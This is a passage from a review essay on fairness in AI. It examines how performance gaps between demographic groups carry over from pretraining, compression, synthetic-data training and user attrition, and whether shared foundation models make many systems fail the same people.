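Some models give a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee that the set contains the right answer, say, 90% of the time. If the sets miss the right answer more often for one group, a developer can correct this by giving that group larger sets. But people make worse decisions with larger sets, so this fix can make the final decisions less equal.

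Cresswell deliberately chose negative cases to warn developers about risks, and he acknowledges that positive interactions exist. He considers the twenty cases strong evidence that conflicts are pervasive, because he mostly limited himself to one technique per goal. That restriction strengthens the evidence, but it doesn't establish how often conflicts occur. If only a fifth of experiments found harm, and there were twenty independent experiments for each of the twenty combinations, someone looking for harm would still have a 79% chance of finding at least one case in every combination. The cases better support his practical advice to measure every relevant property whenever a developer changes one of them.

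Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), who include Havaei, a co-author of the original cascade paper, take a more optimistic view in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. They point out that each goal requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under a different change: fairness when a person's group changes, privacy when one record disappears, and robustness when the setting changes. They argue that the goals conflict because developers usually enforce these requirements on every statistical pattern at once. A causal graph, which maps what influences what, would let developers block only the unacceptable influences.

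One example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects laboratory results, which are a legitimate reason for a different prediction, but it is also linked to the type of insurance, which is not. An ordinary fairness constraint weakens the influence of both and makes the model less accurate, while a model that uses a causal graph of these relationships can ignore insurance and keep the laboratory results.

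In a simulation, the model given the graph scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a model with partial causal knowledge, trained on data from several hospitals, did better at a hospital that neither had seen. However, the researchers had generated the data from that same graph. They measured fairness by how much predictions depended on insurance, and privacy by how well an attacker could guess a patient's insurance, so a model that ignores insurance does well on both almost by definition. The simulation did not measure membership inference, the risk that increased in Chang and Shokri's experiment.

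Binkyte and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and concede that some conflicts may have no solution. They also consider a complete causal graph impractical for foundation models, which would have to rely on indirect methods such as training on examples that differ only in a person's group. Even with a correct graph, a developer could decide which influences to keep, but the model would still have to estimate their strength from a small group's records, of which there may be only 25.

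## How gaps carry over from one stage to the next

Small gaps between groups can compound when an input must pass through several stages. Suppose a voice assistant transcribes a question, translates it, answers it and checks the answer for harm, and each stage succeeds for 98% of questions from group A and 93% from group B. If failures at different stages are independent, all four stages succeed for 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% of A's questions and 0.93⁴ ≈ 75% of B's. The 5-point gap at each stage becomes a 17-point gap overall.

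If the same questions fail at every stage, perhaps because the assistant always performs poorly for certain speakers, the overall success rates remain 98% for A and 93% for B, a gap of 5 points. If no question fails twice, the gap reaches 20 points. In all three cases, B's questions fail between 3.2 and 3.5 times as often as A's. Compounding therefore affects the number of failures much more than the ratio between the two groups' failure rates.

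Out of 1,000 questions from group B, about 5 would fail at both of any two stages if failures were independent, and 70 would if the same questions always failed. To find out which case holds, a researcher has to send the same questions through the whole system and record the result at each stage, because testing each stage on different questions cannot distinguish the two cases.

A later stage of training can repair an earlier gap as well as add to it. To measure how much carries over, a researcher can change the earlier gap by one point, hold everything else fixed, and see how much the final gap changes. A change of 0 points means that nothing carries over, 1 point means that the whole gap does, and more than 1 point means that the gap grows. A correlation between early and late gaps is weaker evidence of carryover, because the data for both stages may contain the same social patterns.

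### From pretraining to adaptation

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the idea that stereotypes a language model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. A weaker version holds only that the pretrained model mostly determines the later harm. To test the hypothesis, they had RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, recognise people's occupations from online biographies and detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

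For biographies, they measured the later gap as

P(correct occupation | "she" biography) ÷ P(correct occupation | "he" biography),

calculated separately for each occupation. They then altered the pretrained model before fine-tuning. In some runs they added random noise to its embeddings or removed a gender direction from them, and in others they skipped pretraining altogether.

Reducing the pretrained model's gender associations hardly changed the gap after fine-tuning. However strongly the researchers reduced them, the model still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from "he" biographies as from "she" biographies. A regression linked the gap to the fine-tuning data instead. A 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio, whereas a large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a rise of only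 0.5%.

Changing the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem either. Balancing the biographies by pronoun had little effect. When the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" from the toxicity data, the pretrained model still classified the word on its own as toxic. A model without pretraining lost its old pattern of bias after the same deletion. So a model can acquire a bias from pretraining that is absent from the task data, although the task data outweigh pretraining when they contain a pattern of their own.

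Later studies of other kinds of adaptation find more continuity. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave Llama, Falcon and Mistral models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. In every model, the differences measured with a task prompt and those measured without one had a correlation of at least 0.94.

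A high correlation means the pattern across occupations persisted, but the differences can still shrink. In the largest Llama model, the average difference fell from 22.0 points to 9.9 with a simple prompt. The published figures for two other models with that prompt are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and prompting is less able than fine-tuning to overwrite a bias because it leaves the weights unchanged.

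In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined when stereotypes appear in models. They tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training on pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and counted how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. In a one-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, this rate rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then changed little, even through fine-tuning and preference training.

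The researchers also copied internal activations from base models into their post-trained versions, and vice versa. The copied activations restored the stereotyped preference about as well as a model's own activations did, so post-training had left the underlying representation largely intact. Similarly, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores of models' output without much changing how demographic groups ranked, but widened the differences in reading level by age and education.

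These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Steed and colleagues measured errors on a task whose training data had strong gender patterns, while Yahia and colleagues measured the model's preference for stereotyped sentences after general-purpose training. A model can keep that preference and still classify biographies mainly by what it learned from biographies. The reverse is also possible, since safety training greatly changed how models weighed gender and race in the hiring experiment described earlier.

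Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce bias during pretraining, but their experiments do not show how. Across 25 mixtures of training data, removing text from Reddit made models more neutral about gender on both tests they used, but moved the race scores on the two tests in opposite directions. Scores also varied among ten models that differed only in their random seed, by 3.9 points overall and by 19.4 points for stereotypes about physical appearance.

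In the position paper *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) argue that other flaws in pretraining data, such as duplicates, wrong labels and imbalance, may also carry over, and warn that fine-tuning can hide these flaws without removing them. They cite an experiment in which wrong labels in the pretraining data always reduced accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, but reduced accuracy on familiar kinds only when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. A developer could therefore miss this sort of harm to a group whose data differ from the test set.

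Given such mixed evidence, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue against requiring model suppliers to remove all bias from their models. They want suppliers to fund research on which biases survive fine-tuning and to disclose which companies use their models. Without that disclosure, a supplier and a company that builds on its model can each blame the other for a gap.

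### From full model to compressed model

Developers often compress a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Pruning* sets many weights to zero, often the smallest ones. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give the standard version for *N* bits:

stored weight = *s* × round(*w*/*s*), where *s* = max|*w*| / (2^(*N*−1) − 1).

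If the largest weight in a set is 1.4, then with 4 bits *s* is 0.2, and a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.4. With 2 bits *s* is 1.4, so the only available values are −1.4, 0 and 1.4, and the same weight becomes 0. Practical methods reduce this rounding error by giving each small block of weights its own *s*. Many also use sample text, called calibration data, to find the weights that need the most precision.

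Compressing a model could reduce accuracy more for rare groups, for two reasons. First, if the calibration data are all in English, a weight that matters only for Bengali looks unimportant. Second, if a group's inputs already lie close to the decision boundary, a small change in the weights can alter the model's answer for many of them.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, gave early evidence of unequal losses. They trained image classifiers to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, and other blond people made up 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors changed as follows. The figures for the pruned models are calculated from the relative increases in the paper.

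| Error | Men, full model | Men, pruned | Others, full model | Others, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond hair missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the first row of the table, where errors rose by 50% for men and 6% for others. But missed blond hair rose more for the others, and total errors rose by about a quarter in both groups, so the table is weak evidence that pruning hurt men more overall. The clearer result is that compression did most harm to images that were already hard to classify. Even the full models correctly classified only about half of the images whose usual label changed after compression, and rare attributes were over-represented among these images.

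The pruning method also affects bias. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that developers could remove up to 90% of a model's weights without adding bias if they selected which weights to remove from across the whole network and then trained the model further.

The best evidence of unequal losses in language models comes from translation. Marie and Fujita compressed five models and tested them in 55 languages with COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. The table shows results for translation from English by two sizes of Qwen3. Each range covers four 4-bit quantization methods.

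| Language | Qwen3-8B, full score | Change at 4 bits | Qwen3-32B, full score | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 85.7 | −0.7 to −0.1 | 87.1 | −0.6 to +0.1 |
| French | 80.8 | −0.8 to −0.2 | 81.7 | −0.2 to 0 |
| Bengali | 76.1 | −2.1 to −0.9 | 80.0 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| Malayalam | 57.9 | −2.8 to −1.5 | 65.4 | −0.9 to 0 |
| Zulu | 42.0 | −2.0 to +1.0 | 54.9 | −3.0 to −0.5 |

At 4 bits, the losses were small and the larger model mostly lost less, although Zulu was an exception. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B lost about 2 COMET points in Japanese and French but up to 17 in Bengali and Malayalam. The researchers note that a COMET point does not mean exactly the same thing in every language, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

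Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found a similar pattern in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Quantizing the models to 3 bits raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, two to four times as much in other languages as in English. A correction for each language, which added 0.12% to the number of parameters, reversed 70–83% of the increase in perplexity in languages with non-Latin scripts. It recovered only 17–28% of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test.

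Changing the calibration data is a simpler remedy. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that calibration text in another language, or in several languages at once, could work better than English text alone. Marie and Fujita found that Bengali calibration text helped when models were quantized to 2 bits but had almost no benefit at 4 bits.

Unlike some other comparisons, *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found no consistent additional loss in low-resource languages across the seven compression methods it tested. It does report an "English bias", because compressed models kept less of their multilingual score than of their knowledge score. But the multilingual score also includes a test of social bias, and the knowledge score includes several easier English tests.

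The results are less uniform when only the English and multilingual versions of MMLU, a knowledge test, are compared. In Llama 3.1 8B, quantization lowered the multilingual score proportionally more than the English one, but pruning did the opposite. After a common 4-bit quantization method, the model kept almost all of its English score and 88% of its multilingual score. After half its weights were pruned with a method called Wanda, it kept 66% of its English score and 73% of its multilingual score.

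Compression can also change how a model treats people, sometimes in ways that only some tests detect. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences on one test fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, where 50% is neutral. But on questions that gave too little information to answer, its bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0. The first measure resembles the one Yahia and colleagues used, so stable scores on sentence pairs do not rule out changes in a model's answers.

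Marcuzzi and colleagues found slightly more stereotyping and unfairness across their tests after quantization, but gaps between subgroups mostly did not widen, except in the fairness of generated text. Developers cannot infer these effects from how much general ability a compressed model keeps, which had no significant correlation with how well it preserved safety, fairness or privacy in experiments by von Rad and colleagues.

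### From one model to the next

Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, either deliberately or because the web now contains so much machine-written text. This can remove rare groups from the data even if each model copies its training data without systematic error. Suppose one record in 1,000 uses a certain dialect. If a model reproduces that share exactly and a developer samples 1,000 new records from it, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them will use the dialect. A new model trained from scratch on that sample alone cannot learn the dialect, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

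Systematic error makes the decline faster. Let a group supply 5% of the original data, and let each model produce text like the group's at only 80% of the rate in its own training data. If every generation trains only on the previous one's output, the share falls to 1.6% after five generations and 0.5% after ten. Real data changes the result. If a fraction *r* of each new training set is real, the share *s* follows

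*s*(next) = *r* × 5% + (1 − *r*) × 0.8 × *s*.

The group's share settles at about 4.2% when half the data are real and at 1.8% when a tenth are. Real data stop the decline without fully reversing it, and only if they still include the group after filtering. Adding the group's own text at more than its natural share would close the rest of the gap.

In 2024, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot simulated chains of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones, in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They found that accuracy, fairness and the representation of minoritized groups could all decline over generations, even when the first dataset was unbiased. They also tested a correction called algorithmic reparation, in which the developer selects training batches to represent groups more equally. This reduced the unfairness, so training on model output need not widen gaps if someone controls each generation's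 training data. However, the developer must know which groups to protect, so a dialect that nobody has labelled could still disappear.

Developers can also train a new model on an older model's labels instead of its text. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a small model label data, then trained a model about 30 times as large on those labels. On an income-prediction task, they measured fairness as the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. They counted a property as passed on only if the larger model did better on it than the smaller one.

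| Training | Fairness | Robustness to unfamiliar styles | Robustness to attacks | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special training for the small model only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Special training for both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The special training for fairness added a penalty whenever predictions varied with a person's sex. When only the small model trained with the penalty, the larger model became fairer than it had been without any penalty, but not fairer than the small model that taught it. The table marks this case "no", even though the larger model kept some of the benefit. The larger model became fairer than the small one only when both trained with the penalty.

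Robustness to unfamiliar styles improved from teacher to student without any such help, probably because a larger model already handles varied language better. A larger model has no similar advantage in fairness if the labels contain the gap. Privacy never carried over, because the larger model memorized more of its new training records. Even when both models were trained to protect privacy, an attacker could extract 26% of the tested text from the larger model and 14% from the smaller one.

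The models had only 14 million and 410 million parameters, and equal rates of predicted high income are not the same as equal accuracy. The experiment is therefore evidence that properties can carry over separately, but a weaker guide to how they would do so in current systems.

### When badly served users leave

A gap can also grow through the people who use a model. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues described this loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. A company trains a model to minimize average error, the group with more errors uses the product less, and the company collects less data from that group for the next version. They write the number of users in each group as

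users(next) = users(now) × retention + new arrivals,

where retention falls as the model's error for the group rises.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups try a product every month. If 90% of group A's users and 80% of group B's stay from one month to the next, A will level off at 1,000 users (100 ÷ 0.1) and B at 500 (100 ÷ 0.2). B then supplies a third of the data, even though equal numbers from both groups try the product. If the next version, trained on this data, serves B worse and B's retention falls to 70%, B will drop to about 333 users. The decline can stop there if losing more data no longer raises the error much, or it can continue until few of B's users remain.

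Average accuracy may rise as people for whom the model works poorly stop using it, because they are no longer counted in the average. A company that tests only on its current users could mistake this for an improvement in the model. To detect the problem, the company would have to compare retention between groups and keep testing on people who have left.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed training the model to do well on the worst-served part of the data instead of on average, which does not require knowing anyone's group. In a test of text autocompletion with users of African American English and of mainstream English, this increased satisfaction among the minority group. If some records are wrong, however, training may focus on fitting those errors.

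The loop is probably weaker for foundation models during pretraining, since most pretraining text does not come from a product's own users. It could matter more in adaptation, where developers learn from users' ratings and conversations. People who pay more because a tokenizer splits their language into many pieces have another reason to leave. But some people cannot leave, such as job applicants whose CVs are screened by the model. They keep supplying data while the model serves them badly, so a group can be poorly served even when its number of users holds steady.

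## How foundation models differ from task-specific models

Much of the evidence so far comes from small, task-specific models, and mechanisms such as averaging and clipping work the same way in a model of any size. But Farnadi and colleagues argue that foundation models make disparities harder to find and repair. They reason that these models train without labels, on huge datasets that rarely record people's groups, for uses nobody can list in advance. One company often builds the model and another deploys it, and many products can use the same model. Most, though not all, of these differences are a matter of degree.

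### Training without labels

In task-specific training, the label determines which features of the input matter. A model trained to detect pneumonia can ignore anything in an X-ray that doesn't help predict pneumonia, which is harmless as long as nobody uses the model for anything else. Foundation models are pretrained without such a label, so they learn whatever helps them predict the next word or a hidden part of an image. Common patterns therefore shape them more than rare ones, even if the rare ones matter to a later user.

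This difference in kind does not clearly favour either type of model, because labels can be biased too. Raman and colleagues cite healthcare models that underdiagnosed disease because they used past medical costs as a proxy for it. In their survey *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2026) describe how pretraining reduces the need for manual labels. They consider this especially valuable in medicine, where a patient's characteristics can influence how a clinician labels an image.

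Foundation models also learn from labels during adaptation, through fine-tuning and human ratings. Many task-specific image models start from a network pretrained on labelled everyday photographs. In the privacy experiments described earlier, neither labelled nor unlabelled photographs consistently led to smaller gaps between age groups.

### Data without group records

Reading a billion documents at one per second, without a break, would take almost 32 years. Developers can inspect a random sample instead, but it may contain nothing from a small group. African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of the general-purpose datasets that Deas and colleagues searched. At that share, a sample of 10,000 documents would contain fewer than one document in African American Language on average.

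A developer who knows each person's group can fit a separate pattern to each group, as in the earlier model with two parameters. Farnadi and colleagues argue that this remedy does not work for foundation models because identifying marginalized groups in their data is too complex.

The three largest medical image collections in the survey by Queiroz and colleagues together contain 66.5 million images and record neither race nor sex. The largest collection that records age, race and sex has 1.1 million images.

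Yet smaller datasets often lack group records too. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics had screened with task-specific models. About 60% of the applicants had not stated their race. Missing group records are therefore a problem for both kinds of model, though a much larger one for foundation models.

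### Uses that nobody can list

The developer of a cancer detector can decide that missed tumours matter most and compare how often the model misses them in each group. A general-purpose model has no single error that matters most. Raman and colleagues therefore decline to prescribe fair outcomes for these models, such as requiring a hiring system to select every group at a rate at least 80% of any other group's.

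Even for a single task, the result can also depend on how someone uses the model. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. A basic prompt produced ten statistically significant differences between groups. Sampling several answers and keeping the most common one produced four, and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning produced none. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one. Counting significant differences is crude, though, because a gap can drop just below the significance threshold without shrinking much.

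Using a better method to adapt a foundation model does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups. Gupta and colleagues found that the adapter with the best overall performance on chest X-rays did not consistently narrow these gaps.

Task-specific models can have a milder version of this problem. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio between these rates is 0.90, and US regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants.

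The researchers could find these cases because pymetrics had a finite list of positions. The clearest difference in kind between task-specific models and foundation models is that the developer of a foundation model has no such list.

### Developers and deployers

Raman and colleagues distinguish *providers*, which make a general-purpose model available to others, from *deployers*, which build it into a product or use it internally. A company can be both, for instance if it substantially modifies a model before using it.

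Some companies built models for other companies to use before foundation models existed. Pymetrics, a hiring software company, served 156 employers. But for each position, the employer chose at least 50 of its own staff as examples of good employees, and pymetrics trained a model for that position on their data. A company that builds a product on a commercial chatbot has no comparable influence over the pretraining of the underlying model.

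Neither the developer of a foundation model nor the organization that deploys it can measure everything that matters. Suppose a court uses a speech model to transcribe hearings. The developer can measure how many words the model gets wrong for speakers of African American English, but only the court can find out whether those errors affect judgments. If they do, the court cannot tell whether the errors come from the pretraining data or a later stage. Raman and colleagues want deployers to disclose information about their users and any personalization, and to test how a system affects decisions as well as how accurate it is. They acknowledge that disclosure does not guarantee accountability.

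Current practice falls well short of this. Reuel and colleagues scored evaluations of social impacts from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside evaluations by topic, so they would not have found those that ignored social impacts, but they included developers' reports whether or not they covered the subject.

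Some developers now report less about their tests for bias than they used to. Meta described its tests in detail when it released OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. In one of ten interviews, someone from a commercial developer said that their company downplays bias in the current political climate. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulators.

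Outside evaluators fill part of the gap, but they focus on popular models. The survey also deliberately left out finished products, so even perfect scores would not show whether anyone had tested the court's transcripts.

### When many systems fail the same person

If several employers use the same model, an applicant whom it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term *outcome homogenization* for the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every system they encounter. They measure it as

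*H* = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates.

The denominator is the share that would fail everywhere if the failures were independent. Suppose two systems each fail 100 of 1,000 people.

| Whom the systems fail | People failed by both | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 100 | 10 |
| People chosen independently | 10 on average | 1 |
| Two separate sets of 100 | 0 | 0 |

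Both systems have an error rate of 10% in every row, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

The ratio can rise even when the systems fail fewer people. If both systems improve until they fail only the same 10 people, *H* increases from 10 to 100, even though both have stopped failing 90 others. Researchers should therefore report both the ratio and the number of people whom every system fails.

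Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that shared training data or a foundation model to fail more of the same people. Sharing data usually had this effect. In tests on credit and census records, models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on separate samples from the same source, though their error rates were almost identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

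Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. The researchers trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and others using CLIP, a foundation model for images and text. The models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that these models learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader training data helped the others avoid. Among the models that used CLIP, those with fixed CLIP weights were more homogeneous than those with fine-tuned weights.

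Fixed weights also led to the most homogeneous outcomes in tests with the language model RoBERTa. But those tests only compared ways of adapting a foundation model. They did not include a model trained from scratch, so they cannot show whether using a foundation model makes outcomes more homogeneous.

### Newer tests on language models

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

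Pairs of models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs. Agreement in the first set was 30 points above chance, so most of it does not require a shared architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If every firm uses the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose at random, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When 20 firms used a variety of language models, it was around 20%. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without any interview than using a single model, but still far more than random selection would. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

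*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested whether such exclusion affects some groups more than others. The researchers had ten open models from different companies choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's apparent race, gender and age, and counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

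| Models | Excluded, all applicants | Least excluded group | Most excluded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.6% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Post-trained | 17.3% | 12.2% | 21.7% |

If each model had independently favoured one of the two applicants at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. Most of the increase after post-training came from the models agreeing more about qualifications. Age accounted for most of the differences between groups, with 20.1% of older applicants excluded and 14.5% of younger ones. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

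"Exclusion" is a strong word for this result, because all ten models compared the same two people for the same job. An applicant counted as excluded if every model ranked them below that one rival. Real applicants face different rivals for different jobs. The study is better evidence that post-training makes separate models agree than that 17% of people would be unable to find work.

### The same pattern without a foundation model

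The pymetrics data cover real decisions. Applicants played online games, and each position's model scored the results. Bommasani and colleagues found that among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have produced roughly 3% and 0.02%.

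Some agreement is expected, since a weak applicant may deserve several rejections. In an earlier experiment with 108 large US employers, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the experiment's fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so the employers had little reason to agree.

Some of the agreement between models also came from their shared input. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a single bad session could count against them in every application during that time. Each of the 939 applicants tested was acceptable to at least 52 of the 495 models. However, to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions, instead of 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

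Homogenization is therefore not unique to foundation models. They could make it more widespread, because one model can serve banks, schools and employers at once, whereas pymetrics screened only job applicants.

Sharing a model can also benefit some applicants. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so half of them found work whichever models the firms used. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances when firms shared a model, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. A shared model therefore reduces the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere. But the average satisfaction covers only those who were hired, and someone whom the shared model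 ranks low would keep losing in later rounds.

### What small groups gain from pretraining

Shared data can protect or harm a small group. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a qualified group that makes up a small share *p* of the population. A random sample of *n* records contains none of its members with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Every model trained on that sample may then reject them, and retraining with a different random seed does not help because the sample still contains no data about the group.

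Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 people, and three companies each have 1,000 records. If each company trains on its own data, each has a 37% chance of having no records from the group, and there is a 5% chance that all three have none. If they all train on one company's records, the chance that all three have none rises to 37%. If they pool their 3,000 records, it falls back to 5%, and there is a 95% chance that every company has at least one example. In this example, sharing data is harmful only when one company's records replace the others' instead of being combined with them.

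Pretraining also reduces how much a model has to learn from a group's own labelled records. In ordinary linear regression, the extra error from estimating the weights is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of records. With 100 weights, this ratio is 0.1 for a group with 1,000 records and 0.001 for one with 100,000. If a pretrained embedding condenses the useful information into 10 numbers, the ratios fall to 0.01 and 0.0001, so the small group's error falls a hundred times as much in absolute terms. The argument fails if the embedding has lost distinctions that matter for the small group.

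Medical imaging offers good evidence that pretraining reduces the need for labeled data. Queiroz and colleagues cite work in which foundation models improved diagnostic accuracy by 11.5% relative to supervised methods, and matched them on unfamiliar data with 1–33% of the labels. *OphMAE* (2026) reports an AUROC of 83% for its foundation model and 71% for its supervised baseline with 100 training samples for glaucoma. These comparisons are not broken down by demographic group.

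Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on publicly available pretrained networks and compared racial groups at two hospitals. None of the classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks X-rays with the disease above those without it. But 107 had a significant difference in false alarms at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other hospital, 54 did, with a median of 6.

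A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still give one group more false alarms if that group's scores are higher overall. Similarly, harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower but could still be separated from harmless ones. With a shared cut-off, the group with higher scores gets more false alarms but also fewer missed diseases.

The researchers found the same pattern when they pretrained their own networks with three different objectives or with racially balanced data, and when they used a network with no pretraining at all. This is strong evidence that pretraining did not create the gap, but there is also no sign that pretraining removed it. A hospital could reduce the difference in false alarms by changing the cut-off, which doesn't require access to the pretraining data.

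Other problems are easier to solve upstream, in the foundation model itself. When OpenAI replaced its tokenizer, Bengali's tokenization premium fell sharply, and every product built on the newer models benefited. A company like pymetrics, by contrast, would have to correct hundreds of separate models. But fine-tuning can undo an upstream repair, and the developer may have little reason to make one. Queiroz and colleagues note that stakeholders in Africa have reported being unable to build foundation models themselves. Fine-tuning takes much less data and computing power, so local institutions can still make some repairs on their own.

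## Whether the gaps share one cause

The argument for a cascade has five premises:

1. Marginalized groups are scarce in the training data, or their data differ from everyone else's.
2. As a result, the model represents these groups poorly.
3. Poor representation produces the other gaps.
4. The gaps then make one another worse.
5. Repairing representation would therefore reduce them all.

Any of these could fail while the others hold.

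### Scarce data and different data

Even a real scarcity of data on a group may matter less than people often assume. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on five tabular and two medical image datasets after removing some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, but not from the test data. They measured the gap as the difference between groups in the share of positive cases, such as people with a high income or a disease, that the model detected.

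In a separate test, they kept the group in the training data but changed 20% of its positive labels to negative. This imitates biased records, such as those of patients whose doctors missed a disease. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Disadvantaged group | Full data | Group removed | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Women | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| High income | Unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 |
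| Reoffending | African Americans | 17 | 16 | 21 |
| Violent crime rate | Communities not classed as white | 33 | 28 | 39 |
| Employment | People not classed as white | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credit risk | People aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Chest X-rays | Women | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Skin conditions | People with very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, both involving women. Removing 80% of the women from the income data raised the gap there only from 8 points to 9. Wrong labels significantly widened the gap in four comparisons. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasize under-representation in training data, but warn developers not to use this as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

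The disadvantaged groups made up between 11% and 52% of the data, so some of them were not scarce. More importantly, the experiments measured accuracy, not the models' internal representations. The table's results on tabular data come from logistic regression, which learns no embeddings and only weights features that people have chosen, such as age and education. If these features predict employment in the same way for every race, a model trained on white people will work for everyone. The image networks did learn their own features, but the experiments did not examine them.

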